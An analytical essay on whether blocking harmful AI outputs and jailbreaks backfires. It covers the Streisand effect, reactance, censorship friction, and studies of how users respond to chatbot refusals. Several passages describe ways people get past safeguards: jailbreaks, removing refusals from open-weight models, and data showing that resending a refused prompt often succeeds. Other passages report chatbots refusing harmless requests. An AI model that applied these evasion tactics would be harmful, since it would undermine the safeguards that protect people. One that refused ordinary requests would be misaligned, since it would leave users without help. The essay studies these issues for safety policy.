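# Does suppressing harmful AI outputs and jailbreaks make them spread?

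## What counts as suppression and what counts as spread

The Streisand effect occurs when an attempt to hide information makes more people aware of it. The name comes from a lawsuit over a photograph. In 2002 Kenneth Adelman photographed the whole coast of California from a helicopter to track erosion, and he put about 12,200 pictures on a public website. One of them showed the singer Barbra Streisand's house in Malibu. According to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, in *Streisand sues photographer for posting pictures of Malibu estate* (2003), she sued him on 20 May 2003 to have the picture removed and to get 50 million dollars in damages for invasion of privacy.

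Hardly anyone had seen the picture before the press picked up the case. Adelman's lawyers told the court that people had downloaded it six times in the previous three and a half months, including twice by Streisand's own attorneys (motion quoted in Techdirt, *Twenty Years Ago Today*, 2023). Five weeks after the filing, the technology blog Techdirt ran the headline *Photo Of Streisand Home Becomes An Internet Hit* (2003). Jansen and Martin, in *The Streisand Effect and Censorship Backfire* (2015), put the total at more than 420,000 downloads within a month. Other accounts give the same number as visits to the website, a looser measure, but the increase is enormous either way. In December the court let the picture stay online (Stanford CIS, *Online Posting of Image of Streisand Estate Upheld by Court*, 2003), and Streisand later paid Adelman's legal costs.

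Mike Masnick, Techdirt's founder, coined the term "Streisand effect" on 5 January 2005 in a post titled *Since When Is It Illegal To Just Mention A Trademark Online?* Lawyers for a beach resort had ordered a website that collects photographs of urinals to stop mentioning the resort. Masnick asked how long it would take lawyers to learn that such threats draw attention to things most people would never have looked at.

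Companies that run AI systems now block requests for weapon instructions, malicious code and sexual images of real people. Platforms delete such material when it appears, along with the tricks people use to get it. If Masnick's rule held for AI, these efforts would publicize what they are meant to suppress. Whether it holds depends on what is being blocked and which kind of spread one counts.

### How an AI system blocks a request

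A chatbot runs on a large language model, a program that has learned to produce text by training on large amounts of it. The user's input, which can be a question, an instruction or an image, is called the prompt. The model's weights are the numbers that store what it has learned and determine how it turns a prompt into an output.

After its first round of training, a model will answer a harmful question about as readily as a harmless one. Developers therefore give it safety training, which uses examples and rewards to train it to decline certain requests. A reply that declines is called a refusal. Because refusing is a learned behavior rather than a fixed rule, an unusually worded request can still get an answer. Many companies therefore add filters, separate programs that check the prompt or the answer and block it regardless of what the model would have done. Help Net Security's *Attackers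 keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes this combination of trained refusals and filters as the common practice.

A jailbreak is a prompt or method that gets a model to produce what these safeguards should block. Some jailbreaks work for only one kind of request, while universal jailbreaks work across many. When a developer learns of a jailbreak, it can issue a patch, a change that stops the jailbreak from working, for instance by training the model on examples of the attack. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls this a game of cat and mouse, because developers need specific examples of failure to train against and attackers keep finding new ones. One project collected over 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) reported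 that sophisticated attackers succeeded around half the time when they had ten attempts.

All of this assumes that the company keeps the weights on its own machines and that users reach the model over the internet. Some developers publish the weights instead. Anyone can download such an open-weight model, run it without a filter, and train it to stop refusing.

### Five acts under one name

Suppression is any act meant to stop people from getting or seeing material. In debates about AI, the word covers at least five kinds of act, which differ in what they leave untouched.

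| Act | Who does it | What it stops | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model itself | One answer to one request | Other wordings, other models |
| Filter | A program the provider runs alongside the model | A prompt or an output | Anything it fails to recognise |
| Takedown of outputs | A platform or web host | The copies on that site | Saved copies, and the tool that made them |
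| Takedown of jailbreak prompts or communities | A platform or web host | The place where people trade prompts | The flaw that the prompts exploit |
| Withholding details of a flaw | Whoever found it, or the developer | Instructions for exploiting it | The flaw, which somebody else may find |

The acts also differ in who notices them. Only the user sees a refusal, unless they post a screenshot. When a platform closes a community, every member finds out, usually on the same day. Withholding may never be noticed. An act of suppression that nobody hears about cannot draw attention to what it suppresses. Streisand's lawyers seem to have understood this. Masnick reports that they tried to file her suit under seal but made a mistake, which led to the publicity. The beach resort's lawyers went further and claimed copyright in their own threatening letter, so that the recipients could not show it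 to anyone. Jansen and Martin list concealment first among the tactics censors use to avoid outrage, and note that if it succeeds, the other tactics may be unnecessary.

So a finding about one row of the table can't be applied to another without an argument. For example, a study of individual users whose requests a chatbot refuses is weak evidence about what happens when a platform bans ten thousand users at once.

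### Attention, access and use

"Spread" is equally ambiguous. It can mean that more people hear of the material (attention), can obtain it (access), or act on it (use). These often change together, but they don't have to.

Access to the photograph of Streisand's house hardly changed, since anybody with a web browser could have opened it in April 2003 as easily as in June. Attention to it rose sharply, and the download figures measure how many people were curious enough to look. They don't measure use, which in this case would mean somebody studying the picture to get into the house. Streisand's complaint touched on both attention and use. In a June 2003 statement headed *Software Tycoon Uses Streisand's Name to Promote His Website* (2003), she objected that enlargements of the pictures exposed the security details of private homes, and said she was asking for the anonymity that Adelman had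 given thousands of other owners. The 420,000 downloads are a fair measure of the damage to her anonymity, but they show very little about whether the picture helped intruders.

Attention can also rise while access falls. In June 2013, the *Guardian* was publishing documents about American surveillance leaked by Edward Snowden, a former intelligence contractor. The Pentagon responded by blocking all or part of the newspaper's website on military bases. Jansen and Martin list this as a case of the Streisand effect because the block became material for comedians and cartoonists. Soldiers could no longer open the blocked pages on work computers, but people who had never read the *Guardian* learned that it was printing something the Pentagon did not want its staff to see. Whether the block backfired therefore depends on whether the outcome is access or attention. The example is limited, though,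 because Jansen and Martin give no figures for either, soldiers could still read the paper at home, and the story was dominating the news that summer anyway.

With AI, the gap between these outcomes is wide. A news story about a jailbreak may reach a million readers. A few thousand of them might be able to find a working copy of the prompt, fewer will try it, and fewer still will do anything with the answer beyond showing it to a friend. Almost all the harm comes from that last group, so a developer should accept a good deal of attention in exchange for a modest fall in use, and should not accept a rise in use even to avoid press coverage entirely.

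### More than there would otherwise have been

Suppression backfires when it leads to more attention, access or use than there would have been without it. Jansen and Martin make the same comparison in their account of the Streisand effect, in which suppression stimulates more demand "than would have occurred if no action had been taken". Most popular examples instead compare the numbers before and after the suppression.

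The trouble with that is simple arithmetic. Call the level before the suppression B, the level afterwards S, and the level that the same later period would have seen with no suppression N. The effect of the suppression is S − N. A before-and-after count gives S − B, which is the sum of two things:

S − B = (S − N) + (N − B)

The last term is the drift, or what would have happened to the material anyway. The count gives the right answer only when the drift is zero, and nobody can observe N directly.

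Suppose a forum post containing a jailbreak draws 1,000 readers on Monday, 2,000 on Tuesday and 4,000 on Wednesday. Moderators delete it that night, people repost it in protest, and the copies draw 5,000 readers on Thursday. If readership would otherwise have doubled again to 8,000, the deletion kept 3,000 readers away, even though the rise of a quarter since Wednesday makes it look like a backfire. The opposite mistake is also possible. If a platform deletes a post just as people are getting bored with it, the platform may credit the deletion for a collapse in readership that would have happened anyway.

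Material is usually already attracting attention when someone tries to suppress it, since people seldom bother to suppress what nobody is looking at. In 2012 a nine-year-old Scottish girl, Martha Payne, was photographing her school lunches for a blog. The chef Jamie Oliver praised the blog, it received three million hits in two months, and the local council then banned her from taking pictures. National newspapers reported the ban, and the council soon reversed it. Jansen and Martin class this as a backfire, which is hard to dispute as a judgement about the council's reputation. It is unclear how many of the blog's later readers came because of the ban, since the blog was already popular and the council imposed the ban because of that popularity.

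The photograph of Streisand's house is unusual because the drift was close to zero, with only six downloads in three and a half months. The motion to the court also gives a rough baseline. The whole site had 14,418 downloads in the same period, or a little more than one for each of its 12,200 pictures. Nothing else was about to make picture number 3850 famous. Any sensible guess at N is a handful of downloads, against 420,000, so a before-and-after count is enough here. Few later cases are this clean, so it would be a mistake to read them the same way.

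People also confuse backfiring with merely failing. If attackers get past a safeguard half the time in ten attempts, that is a poor result for the developer, but it doesn't necessarily mean the safeguard caused more harmful output than an unguarded model would have produced. Showing that would require evidence that the safeguard drew in people who would otherwise have stayed away, or made those who came try harder. In a wide range of cases between success and backfire, suppression has little effect either way. Jansen and Martin themselves think that the powerful party usually gets its way and that the famous cases are famous because they surprise people.

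The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a similar comparison when it defines a model's marginal risk as the risk that its release adds to what existing models and other technologies already pose. The benefit of a takedown should be measured the same way. If a dozen other services will produce the same image, shutting down one service changes access very little, and a study of only that service will overstate the benefit.

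### Regeneration, patches and released weights

A photograph spreads by copying, and each copy stays as good as the original for as long as someone keeps it, as with the picture of the Malibu house that people saved in 2003. Harmful AI material differs in several ways, some of which help it spread and others of which hinder it.

Even if a platform deletes every copy of a fake image, anyone with the same tool and a similar prompt can make another, perhaps a worse one. The number of copies left online is therefore a poor measure of access, which depends mostly on whether the tool still works and who can use it. This also weakens one form of the Streisand effect, in which people rush to save copies of a deleted output. Those copies add little to anyone's access if the output always took only a few seconds to make.

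Unlike a photograph, a jailbreak can stop working. Once the developer patches the model, a prompt that thousands of people have saved may be useless to all of them, even if it is more widely known than ever. How long that protection lasts is less certain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that many leading models now resist most of the jailbreak methods it illustrates, but that people continue to find new ones. Publicity may shorten the time before the next jailbreak if it leads more people to look for one.

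That remedy depends on somebody controlling the model. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, point out that the host of a closed model can give every user a fix at once, whereas a fix for an open-weight model works only where the people running it choose to install it. Anyone who wants the old flaw can keep the old version, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights after release. One person who removes the refusals can also share the altered model with everyone else. Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, wrote the framework with Z.AI, a Chinese developer that publishes open models, so Z.AI is acknowledging a weakness that its own models share.

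Open weights do not give everyone equal access. Tse and colleagues note that running and retraining the largest models takes so much computing power and skill that the risk of their misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups. Far more people can run and retrain smaller models. When people run a downloaded model of any size on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they do and can estimate use only from the outputs that appear elsewhere. A company that hosts a model, however, can count the prompts it blocks and see what the same user tries afterwards.

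## Theories of why suppression spreads or contains information

What a user does after a refusal depends on how badly they want the answer and how much trouble another attempt would be. Theories of backfire focus on how a ban can make people want something more, while theories of containment start from the observation that most people will usually not go to much trouble for anything.

### Why a ban attracts attention

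A ban can draw people to the material for three distinct reasons, which often occur together. The fight over the material is interesting to watch, the ban is evidence that the material is worth having, and many people find censorship offensive.

In 2003 the Fox News network sued the comedian Al Franken, claiming that it owned the phrase "fair and balanced", which he had used in the title of a book. Fox lost, and Jansen and Martin report that the publicity sent the book to the top of the bestseller lists. People learned about the book by following the dispute, and they didn't need to think it contained a secret.

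In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom describes how a ban can be evidence that an idea is valuable. He defines an attention hazard as the risk created by merely drawing attention to a potent idea, even one that is already public. Somebody who wants to do harm must work out which of countless methods are most likely to succeed, and a public debate about which attack is hardest to defend against helps them choose. A clumsy attempt to stop the debate can also help, because an adversary who notices it may infer that the idea is valuable and put more effort into it. As an example of censorship bringing a book more readers, Bostrom cites Peter Wright's *Spycatcher*, a "rather dull" book that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

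Users can learn more about which information is dangerous from a selective ban than from a broad one. If a chatbot answers ninety-nine questions about a chemical and declines the hundredth, the user can infer that the hundredth answer is the dangerous one. The user couldn't infer this if the chatbot declined every question about the chemical, including the harmless ones. This creates a trade-off for developers, because narrow refusals are much better for people with innocent questions.

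Suppression can offend people enough that they spread material they have no interest in. In 2010 the American government pressed several internet companies to cut off WikiLeaks, a site that published leaked official documents, and activists responded by creating hundreds of copies of the site. Some of them had probably read very little of what they were hosting but objected to the pressure.

An organisation that openly withholds information arouses some of the same curiosity as a censor, even though it isn't trying to change what other people publish. If a developer announces that it has built a model too dangerous to release, rivals learn that such a model is possible and thieves learn that it is worth stealing. But the developer has silenced nobody, so there is less conflict to attract attention and less cause for offence, and the main danger is what the announcement reveals.

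Even a small backfire can matter. Jansen and Martin compare partly censored information to an onion, with a few well-informed people at the core and, in each layer outwards, more people who know less. Knowledge of Echelon, a surveillance system that the United States ran with four allies, stayed in the inner layers for years. The investigator Nicky Hager published a book about it in 1996, and people who studied surveillance knew of it, but most of the public did not until Snowden's disclosures in 2013.

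In a political scandal, the censor has most to fear from the wider public, which includes the voters. When the suppressed information is a method for making a weapon or malicious software, the danger may come from a few hundred capable people who read the same forum. A takedown that draws their attention to the method can do real damage even if no newspaper reports it. Takedowns probably attract attention within a forum far more often than they attract national attention, because much less is needed to trigger it.

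### Reactance

In 1966 the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed that people who believe they are free to do something will want to regain that freedom when somebody threatens it or takes it away. He called this motivation reactance. Rosenberg, Coulson, Falco and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, divide the process into four steps: a person has a freedom, something threatens or eliminates it, the person feels reactance, and the person tries to restore the freedom.

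The first step excludes many cases because a freedom counts only if the person knows about it and feels able to exercise it. Someone who has never thought of asking a chatbot for malicious code therefore loses no freedom when the developer blocks it. The theory predicts more resistance when a company takes away something its users already do, such as generating a kind of image they could make last month. Severe threats provoke more reactance than mild ones, and words like "must" provoke more than words like "perhaps". Brehm also expected a stronger reaction when nothing else could meet the same need, although Rosenberg and colleagues note that few researchers have tested this.

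People may try to restore a lost freedom directly by doing the forbidden thing. Rosenberg and colleagues give the example of underage American students who drank more after the drinking age rose from 18 to 21. Others may watch or encourage someone else doing it, or become hostile to whoever imposed the restriction. People can also feel reactance when they only see others lose a freedom, though it takes longer to set in.

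These responses affect the spread of harmful material differently. A user who looks for a jailbreak after a refusal may increase access to the material, one who posts an angry screenshot increases attention to it, and one who cancels their subscription does neither. An experimenter who finds that users are annoyed has therefore found reactance, but not necessarily backfire.

Reactance also weakens when resistance looks hopeless. In *Reactance Versus Rationalization*, Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons (2012) told some participants that a restriction was sure to come into effect and others that the same restriction might not. Compared with a control group, participants who thought it was certain viewed the restriction more favourably and valued the lost freedom less, while those who thought it might not take effect reacted in the opposite way. Laurin's explanation, in the Association for Psychological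 Science's *People Rationalize Situations They're Stuck With*, is that people have no reason to fight a rule they can't change, but if they have a chance of beating it, wanting the freedom more is useful.

A chatbot's refusal is far from absolute, since the user can immediately reword the request and may well have read that other people get past refusals. A safeguard that visibly fails now and then could provoke more attempts, not just more successful ones, than a safeguard that almost never fails.

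### Outrage needs an organiser

Brian Martin's model of backfire describes how private annoyance turns into public outrage, or fails to. In the version he wrote with Jansen, powerful people reduce outrage in five ways. They cover up what they did, disparage the target, reinterpret the events (for instance by lying or blaming someone else), use courts and other official channels to give an appearance of justice, and intimidate or reward the people involved. Their opponents can expose the act, vouch for the target, present the events as an injustice, rally the public instead of relying on official channels, and resist intimidation and rewards. The outcome depends largely on which side uses its tactics more effectively.

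In 2009 the commodity trader Trafigura obtained a British court order that barred the press from reporting a parliamentary question about the alleged dumping of toxic waste in Ivory Coast, or mentioning that the order existed. The *Guardian* announced that it could not report a question in Parliament, without saying which one or why. Twitter users worked out the missing details overnight, and by morning two blogs and a magazine had published the question. Trafigura gave up trying to block the reporting by midday.

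Concealment worked much better for the CIA, which had plotted with the mafia in 1960 and 1961 to assassinate Fidel Castro. Officials denied the rumours and dismissed the reporters who pursued them as a lunatic fringe. They could deny the plot until a Senate investigation confirmed it in 1975. By then, in Jansen and Martin's view, the public was already worn out by outrage over Watergate.

The model is better at explaining such cases afterwards than at predicting them, and it includes no estimate of how often suppression backfires. Jansen and Martin acknowledge that a collection of backfires has no control group, and that the most successful censorship never comes to light. Still, the model gives some reason to expect some kinds of AI suppression to backfire more than others. A user who gets a refusal is usually alone, whereas the members of a banned community already know each other, share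 a grievance and can call themselves victims. A woman who asks a website to remove a fake sexual image of herself is hard to portray as the powerful side, so a campaign against her would have trouble winning sympathy.

### Why leaky barriers can still work

The political scientist Margaret Roberts studies Chinese censorship, which works even though information constantly gets past it. Her *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission* (2017) divides this censorship into fear, friction and flooding.

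Fear means threatening or punishing people for what they say, and the Chinese government uses it mainly against journalists, activists and others with a large audience. Friction means making information slower or more expensive to reach, which Roberts compares to a tax. The standard example is the Great Firewall, which blocks selected foreign websites. People can get around it with a virtual private network (VPN), a service that routes their connection through another country, but they have to find one, install it and often pay for it. Flooding means drowning out unwelcome information with distractions. Roberts and her co-authors estimate that government workers write about 448 million distracting social media posts a year.

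Surveys found that only about 3 to 5 percent of urban residents in China used a VPN. Many of those who knew the Firewall could be bypassed but didn't bypass it said they had no reason to, didn't know how or found it too bothersome. Very few said they were afraid. Roberts also points out that about equal numbers of Twitter users regularly gave their location as mainland China and as Hong Kong, where the site was open, even though the mainland had around a hundred times as many people online. If mainlanders had wanted Twitter as much as Hong Kongers did, the block would have kept out about 99 percent of the mainlanders who would have used it. The true figure is probably lower, since many mainlanders were content with Chinese sites.

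Friction also avoids much of the outrage in Martin's model because people do not notice it. Only half of the urban internet users in one survey knew that the Firewall existed, and people who reach a blocked page may take it for a technical fault. Those who do recognise censorship are often angry about it, though their objections depend on what the government is blocking. Roberts reports that Chinese citizens support regulating spam, pornography and false information, but largely oppose limits on individual freedoms.

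Friction fails when people suddenly have a strong reason to persist. VPN use rises after disasters such as the 2015 explosion in Tianjin. In *How Sudden Censorship Can Increase Access to Information* (2018), Hobbs and Roberts argue that a sudden block on something people use every day gives them a reason to learn evasion, which then opens up other blocked material. In a later review, *Resilience to Online Censorship* (2020), Roberts lists the conditions for resisting censorship as awareness of it, incentives to seek the information and resources to get around the block. These exceptions fit reactance theory fairly well, since a sudden block takes away a freedom that people know they have.

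Applying the Chinese result to AI is risky for two reasons. First, a Chinese user who gives up on a blocked site usually turns to a domestic one, which the government also censors, but someone who gives up on one chatbot may turn to another with weaker safeguards. The reluctance to make an effort that helps censorship in China could therefore lead AI users to the material. Second, the people who get past censorship in China are mostly younger, richer, better educated and interested in politics, which is why Roberts calls friction a regressive tax. AI safeguards will likewise stop casual users more readily than skilled and determined ones. That is very useful when thousands of casual users do the harm, as with fake sexual images, but less useful when a few experts could do most of it.

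### When more attention means more access

A simple model shows how large a backlash has to be before it outweighs the friction. The numbers are invented for illustration. Let R be the number of people who would obtain the material if nobody interfered. Suppression brings publicity, which adds A new seekers, but it also stops a share s of everyone, old seekers and new. The number who obtain the material is then

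(1 − s) × (R + A)

This is greater than R only if

A / R > s / (1 − s)

If 1,000,000 people originally seek the material (R), publicity adds 500,000 more (A), and a barrier stops 60 percent of all seekers (s = 0.6), then 600,000 people obtain it, 40 percent fewer than before. Publicity would have to add more than 1.5 million seekers for access to rise. That threshold depends on the strength of the barrier. New seekers need to exceed only one-ninth of the original number if the barrier stops 10 percent of people, but nine times the original number if it stops 90 percent. Streisand's lawsuit stopped nobody because the photograph stayed online, so s was zero and any new seekers the publicity brought in increased access.

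In the formula, new seekers are as persistent as the old ones. They could be easier to stop if they are only curious, or harder if they are angry. The formula also keeps s fixed, but publicity can lower it by teaching people how to get around the barrier. In the example, access rises above a million if s drops below one third.

A less obvious assumption is that every seeker matters equally. Suppose that 1,000 of the original million would use the material to do harm, and that they are so determined that the barrier stops only a tenth of them. Suppose also that 200 of the 500,000 new seekers are equally dangerous and determined. Then 0.9 × 1,200 = 1,080 dangerous people obtain the material, more than the original 1,000. Total access still falls by about 40 percent, so a developer who looked only at total traffic would count this as a success.

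### Publicity that brings a patch

Jailbreaks need a different calculation, because publicity alerts the developer as well as potential users. For example, if 200 people share a jailbreak in a private group and the developer takes 240 days to find and patch it, the group has 200 × 240 = 48,000 user-days of access, where a user-day is one person able to use the jailbreak for one day. If an attempt to delete the prompt instead attracts 20,000 users, they have 40,000 user-days of access if the developer patches it in 2 days, and 200,000 if the patch takes 10 days. In this example, publicity reduces total access only if the patch takes less than 2.4 days.

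These figures are also invented, and the result depends heavily on the 240 days. If the developer would have found the quiet jailbreak after 30 days anyway, the private group would use it for only 6,000 user-days, and the developer would have to patch the famous version in about seven hours to limit its use to the same total.

Counting user-days also gives a day of use by a bored teenager the same weight as a day of use by a professional criminal. If each member of the private group did ten times as much harm per day as a typical newcomer, the group's 48,000 user-days would be as harmful as 480,000 newcomer user-days, and publicity would reduce the harm even with a ten-day wait. However, the calculation assumes that the patch ends all use, and some of the 20,000 may find a variant that still works. It also doesn't apply to open-weight models, where publicity attracts users but may never lead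 to a patch.

### How much a late removal prevents

A platform that takes down a post can prevent only the views that have not happened yet. Interest in most posts fades quickly, and one can measure how quickly by the half-life h, the time in which a post collects half of all the exposure it will ever get. If interest decays exponentially, meaning that it halves again over each further half-life, a removal after a delay d prevents this share of the total:

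2^(−d/h)

For a post with a half-life of 20 hours, 48 hours is 2.4 half-lives, so removing it after two days prevents about 19 percent of the exposure (2^(−2.4) ≈ 0.19). The table applies the formula to half-lives that *The effectiveness of moderating harmful online content* (Schneider and Rizoiu, 2023) takes from an earlier survey of social media posts.

| Platform | Half-life | Prevented by removal after 2 hours | After 24 hours | After 48 hours |
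|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | 24 minutes | 3% | almost none | almost none |
| Facebook | 105 minutes | 45% | almost none | almost none |
| Instagram | 20 hours | 93% | 44% | 19% |
| YouTube | 8.8 days | 99% | 92% | 85% |

The formula leaves out copies and replies, and it probably makes interest fade too completely. Schneider and Rizoiu use a more realistic model, in which each harmful post directly triggers an average of n further harmful posts, which trigger others in turn. As long as n is below 1 the chain dies out, after an average of 1/(1 − n) posts including the first. Removing every harmful post after a fixed delay lowers n to some smaller number m, and so shortens the whole chain. The share of posts prevented is

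(n − m) / (1 − m)

A cut in n, the average number of further posts each post triggers, matters most when a topic is spreading fast. If removal lowers n by a third, from 0.9 to 0.6, the average chain shrinks from 10 posts to 2.5, a fall of 75 percent. Lowering n by a third from 0.3 to 0.2 shortens the average chain by only 12.5 percent.

Schneider and Rizoiu fitted the model to Twitter posts from the second half of 2022, including 479,051 with the hashtag #climatescam. The typical half-life for that hashtag was about 7.5 minutes, so under the exponential formula, removal after 24 hours would be pointless. In their model, removal at that point still gives a 29 percent reduction. Part of the difference arises because the decay has a long tail, and their figures imply that roughly 14 percent of direct responses arrive after the first day. The rest comes from the chains of responses that those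 late ones would have started. For discussions under #americafirst and a similar hashtag, where each post triggered fewer others, the reduction was 13 percent.

Schneider and Rizoiu predicted these percentages from a fitted model and did not observe any removals. They assumed that harmful posts spread like other posts on the same topic, and that the platform also catches every harmful response within the same delay. A platform that misses reposts would do worse.

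The model also leaves out the Streisand effect, since a removal never makes anyone more eager to post. One can add a crude version to the Instagram example by assuming that a takedown angers people into sharing copies the platform cannot catch. To cancel the benefit of the removal, those copies would have to reach 19 percent of the post's normal audience if the post was removed at 48 hours, or 93 percent if it was removed at 2 hours.

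## Experiments and chat logs on what people do when refused

Psychologists who study reactance sometimes lead people to expect a speech arguing for a particular position, but never let anyone hear it. They tell some of these people that a group has censored the speech, then check whether those people's own opinions move towards its position. They also vary who the censor is, because people who dislike the censor may side with the speaker just to disagree with the censor, whereas reactance should move people even when they like the censor.

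An experiment like this measures opinions, and someone can come to sympathise with a censored speech without ever looking for a copy. Even wanting the material doesn't change how many people have it unless they go on to open it or pass it on.

Experiments on AI refusals have concentrated on how people feel when a chatbot refuses them, more than on the later steps that matter here, which are trying again, asking a different model and telling other people.

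### How people feel about a refusal

Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States through Prolific, which pays people to take part in research. Each participant put two questions to each of four chatbots and rated every reply on scales from 1 to 7, which gave 3,840 sets of ratings. Each question looked innocent on its own but came with a motive that the participant had to imagine having. For instance, one participant might ask how to make fire without matches as a camper learning survival skills, while another might ask in order to destroy evidence of a crime.

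A language model had written the replies in advance, following five patterns. The scores below are the averages implied by Zheng and colleagues' regression.

| Reply | What the chatbot does | Frustration | Would use it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full answer | Gives everything the user asked for | 2.3 | 5.5 |
| Partial compliance | Gives general information without usable detail, and doesn't mention holding anything back | 3.4 | 4.3 |
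| Redirection | Declines, but offers something related | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why | 4.6 | 3.3 |
| Direct refusal | Declines without explanation | 5.2 | 2.5 |

People reacted worst to direct refusals, while partial compliance came closest to a full answer. Compared with a full answer, a direct refusal raised frustration by 2.85 points and partial compliance raised it by 1.11. Disturbance, meaning how bothered or hurt people felt, rose by 1.58 points with a direct refusal and 0.26 with partial compliance.

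Zheng and colleagues also asked participants how ethically appropriate each reply was. Participants rated full answers highest and direct refusals lowest, even though half of their questions came with a malicious purpose. The motive had almost no effect on the ratings. A developer who judged safeguards by user ratings would therefore keep very few of them.

Frustration depended somewhat on the motive. After a direct refusal, it averaged about 5.4 for people playing an innocent role and 4.9 for people playing a malicious one. Zheng and colleagues conclude the opposite, that people with malicious motives react worse to refusals, based on coefficients that compare each refusal with a full answer. But their model has a separate term for chatbots that refuse the wrong requests, and that term applies to every innocent request that met a refusal. With that term included, innocent users are more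 frustrated than malicious ones after a direct refusal, and the two groups are about equal after partial compliance.

That result fits reactance theory, since a person with a good reason for asking has more cause to feel entitled to an answer. It also means that anger about a refusal is weak evidence that a user is dangerous. If the angriest users are innocent, many of those who try again will do no harm with what they get, although they may well complain in public.

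However, we can't tell from this experiment whether people who dislike a refusal go on to increase attention or access to what the model refused, because participants couldn't rephrase the question, open another chatbot or post a screenshot. They were also only pretending to want an answer, so they lost nothing when they didn't get one. Real users might be much angrier, or might just move on. The result closest to a measure of behaviour is the three-point drop in willingness to use the chatbot again after a direct refusal. Some of those users would presumably give up on the question and others would take it to a competitor, with very different effects on access.

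### Whether moralising makes it worse

A refusal that criticises people might annoy them more than a blunt one. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 recent models and classified the 3,200 replies. The models complied fully in 17 percent of the replies and partly in another 4 percent.

Li and colleagues sorted models' reasons for refusing by where each reason placed responsibility. A refusal can cite the model's inability, the model's own rules, or the harmfulness or wrongness of the request. Most of the 16 models relied mainly on the last kind of reason, which puts the blame on the user. They also tended to refuse explicitly, and when they softened a refusal, they usually suggested a safer alternative rather than apologising or expressing sympathy.

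Li and colleagues suspect that moralising refusals can leave people feeling ashamed or provoked, and that the stated reason may influence whether users change their minds, lose trust in the model or simply rephrase the request. They studied only what the models wrote, so these are hypotheses about users. *Let Them Down Easy!* provides some evidence against the simplest version of the first hypothesis. Zheng and colleagues defined a refusal with a reason using a sample reply that made a moral objection, warning that the information could enable harmful activities. Participants still found refusals with a reason less frustrating than refusals without one. Li and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people also found brief denials more frustrating than informative ones. None of these experiments compared a moral objection with a neutral reason, such as a company rule, so the effect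 of moralising itself is still unclear.

### What happens to the anger

*Let Them Down Easy!* collected its ratings right after each reply. People may feel differently a day later, and interviews with users who have experienced real refusals suggest that some do.

In *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) studied people who use chatbots for mental health support. They surveyed 32 users and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. Thirteen of the surveyed users had been refused by a chatbot. Most were not looking for anything dangerous. One man mentioned that alcohol made him more tired than it used to, and the chatbot replied that it could not give medical advice and that he should see a doctor.

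Several interviewees described strong reactions to being refused. One felt "kind of betrayed" when a chatbot declined to help with an online argument, and another said it was like losing a friend. Some later viewed the refusals more favorably. The man who felt he was losing a friend decided that the chatbot had been right to send him to a professional and wished he had listened sooner. The user who felt betrayed accepted that the program was trying to be safe but still felt that nobody could help.

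The survey results are consistent with this. Tang and colleagues asked both groups to rate examples of refusals on a scale from extremely harmful to extremely helpful, with 4 as the midpoint. The ratings averaged 3.49 for effects within hours and 4.07 for effects over days or longer. This change in attitude resembles what Laurin, Kay and Fitzsimons found when participants thought a restriction was certain, but a few interviews can't show that the same process was involved.

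Anger can also lead people to hide their intentions. One professional said that when she has to report a client's suicidal intentions, the client often decides to tell her nothing next time. She can try to repair the relationship, but she doubted that a chatbot could. When a user learns to hide their purpose from a chatbot, the model has less information for judging whether to answer, though the user doesn't want the material any more than before.

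One interviewee disliked blunt refusals but preferred them to gentle changes of subject, because she could at least tell that something she had said was "tripping the system". That information is equally useful to an innocent person who wants to avoid a misunderstanding and to someone testing what the model will refuse. Both learn much less from partial compliance, in which the model never mentions that it is holding back.

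People sometimes publicise refusals. Tang and colleagues drew their examples from news reports and Reddit posts and found that most were complaints, though they note that people rarely post about refusals that went well. A complaint mostly spreads the news that the model refused. Unlike the photograph of Streisand's house, the answer the user wanted does not exist yet, so nobody can copy it. The post can increase access only if readers try the request themselves or if the replies include a way around the refusal.

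### Resending a prompt

The best evidence on retries after a refusal comes from WildChat, a public collection of 4.8 million conversations with ChatGPT models. Its users got free access in exchange for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Deshmukh, Benedict and colleagues (2026), in *The Garden of Forking Prompts*, studied how people in this collection write and revise requests for stories. They kept English prompts of at least 20 words and used a language model to pick out the story requests, which left 275,635 prompts. Of these, 43.5 percent had sexual, fetish or crude bodily content, compared with 8.5 percent of the larger set they came from. The models refused about 23 percent of the explicit story prompts and 1.9 percent of the others.

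Deshmukh and colleagues followed a person's successive attempts by grouping prompts with similar wording and linking each one to the most similar earlier prompt. The links form a tree that starts with one request and branches as the user tries different versions. They found 24,291 trees with more than one prompt. Half had three prompts or fewer, and the largest had 1,811. In 94.2 percent of the links, the earlier prompt was in a different conversation, so anyone who looked at one conversation at a time would have missed nearly all of this behaviour.

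They counted a prompt as a resend if it had essentially the same text as the previous one and came within 120 minutes of it. Among sensitive prompts, a category they don't define, 17 percent of those that followed a refusal were resends, compared with 8 percent of those that followed other replies. Because they compared the same users in both situations, the difference can't simply come from stubborn people getting more refusals.

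People resend prompts for ordinary reasons, as the 8 percent shows. For example, a user who liked a story may send the same request again to get another version. Refusals were associated with about nine additional resends per hundred follow-up prompts.

The 17 percent could overstate or understate how many people try again. It is a share of follow-up prompts, so it leaves out users who gave up after the refusal. But it also counts only people who sent the same words again. People who reworded the request to make it look more innocent were also trying to get past the refusal, and they would fall in the remaining 83 percent, along with people who changed the plot because they had lost interest in the first idea.

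Resending a refused prompt often worked. For the average user, about 36 percent of resends avoided another refusal. Among users who tried both ways, resends succeeded 28 percent of the time in a new conversation and 7 percent in the same one. A chatbot's output is partly random, so the same prompt can be refused once and answered the next time. In the same conversation, the model's input also includes its earlier refusal, which probably makes another refusal more likely.

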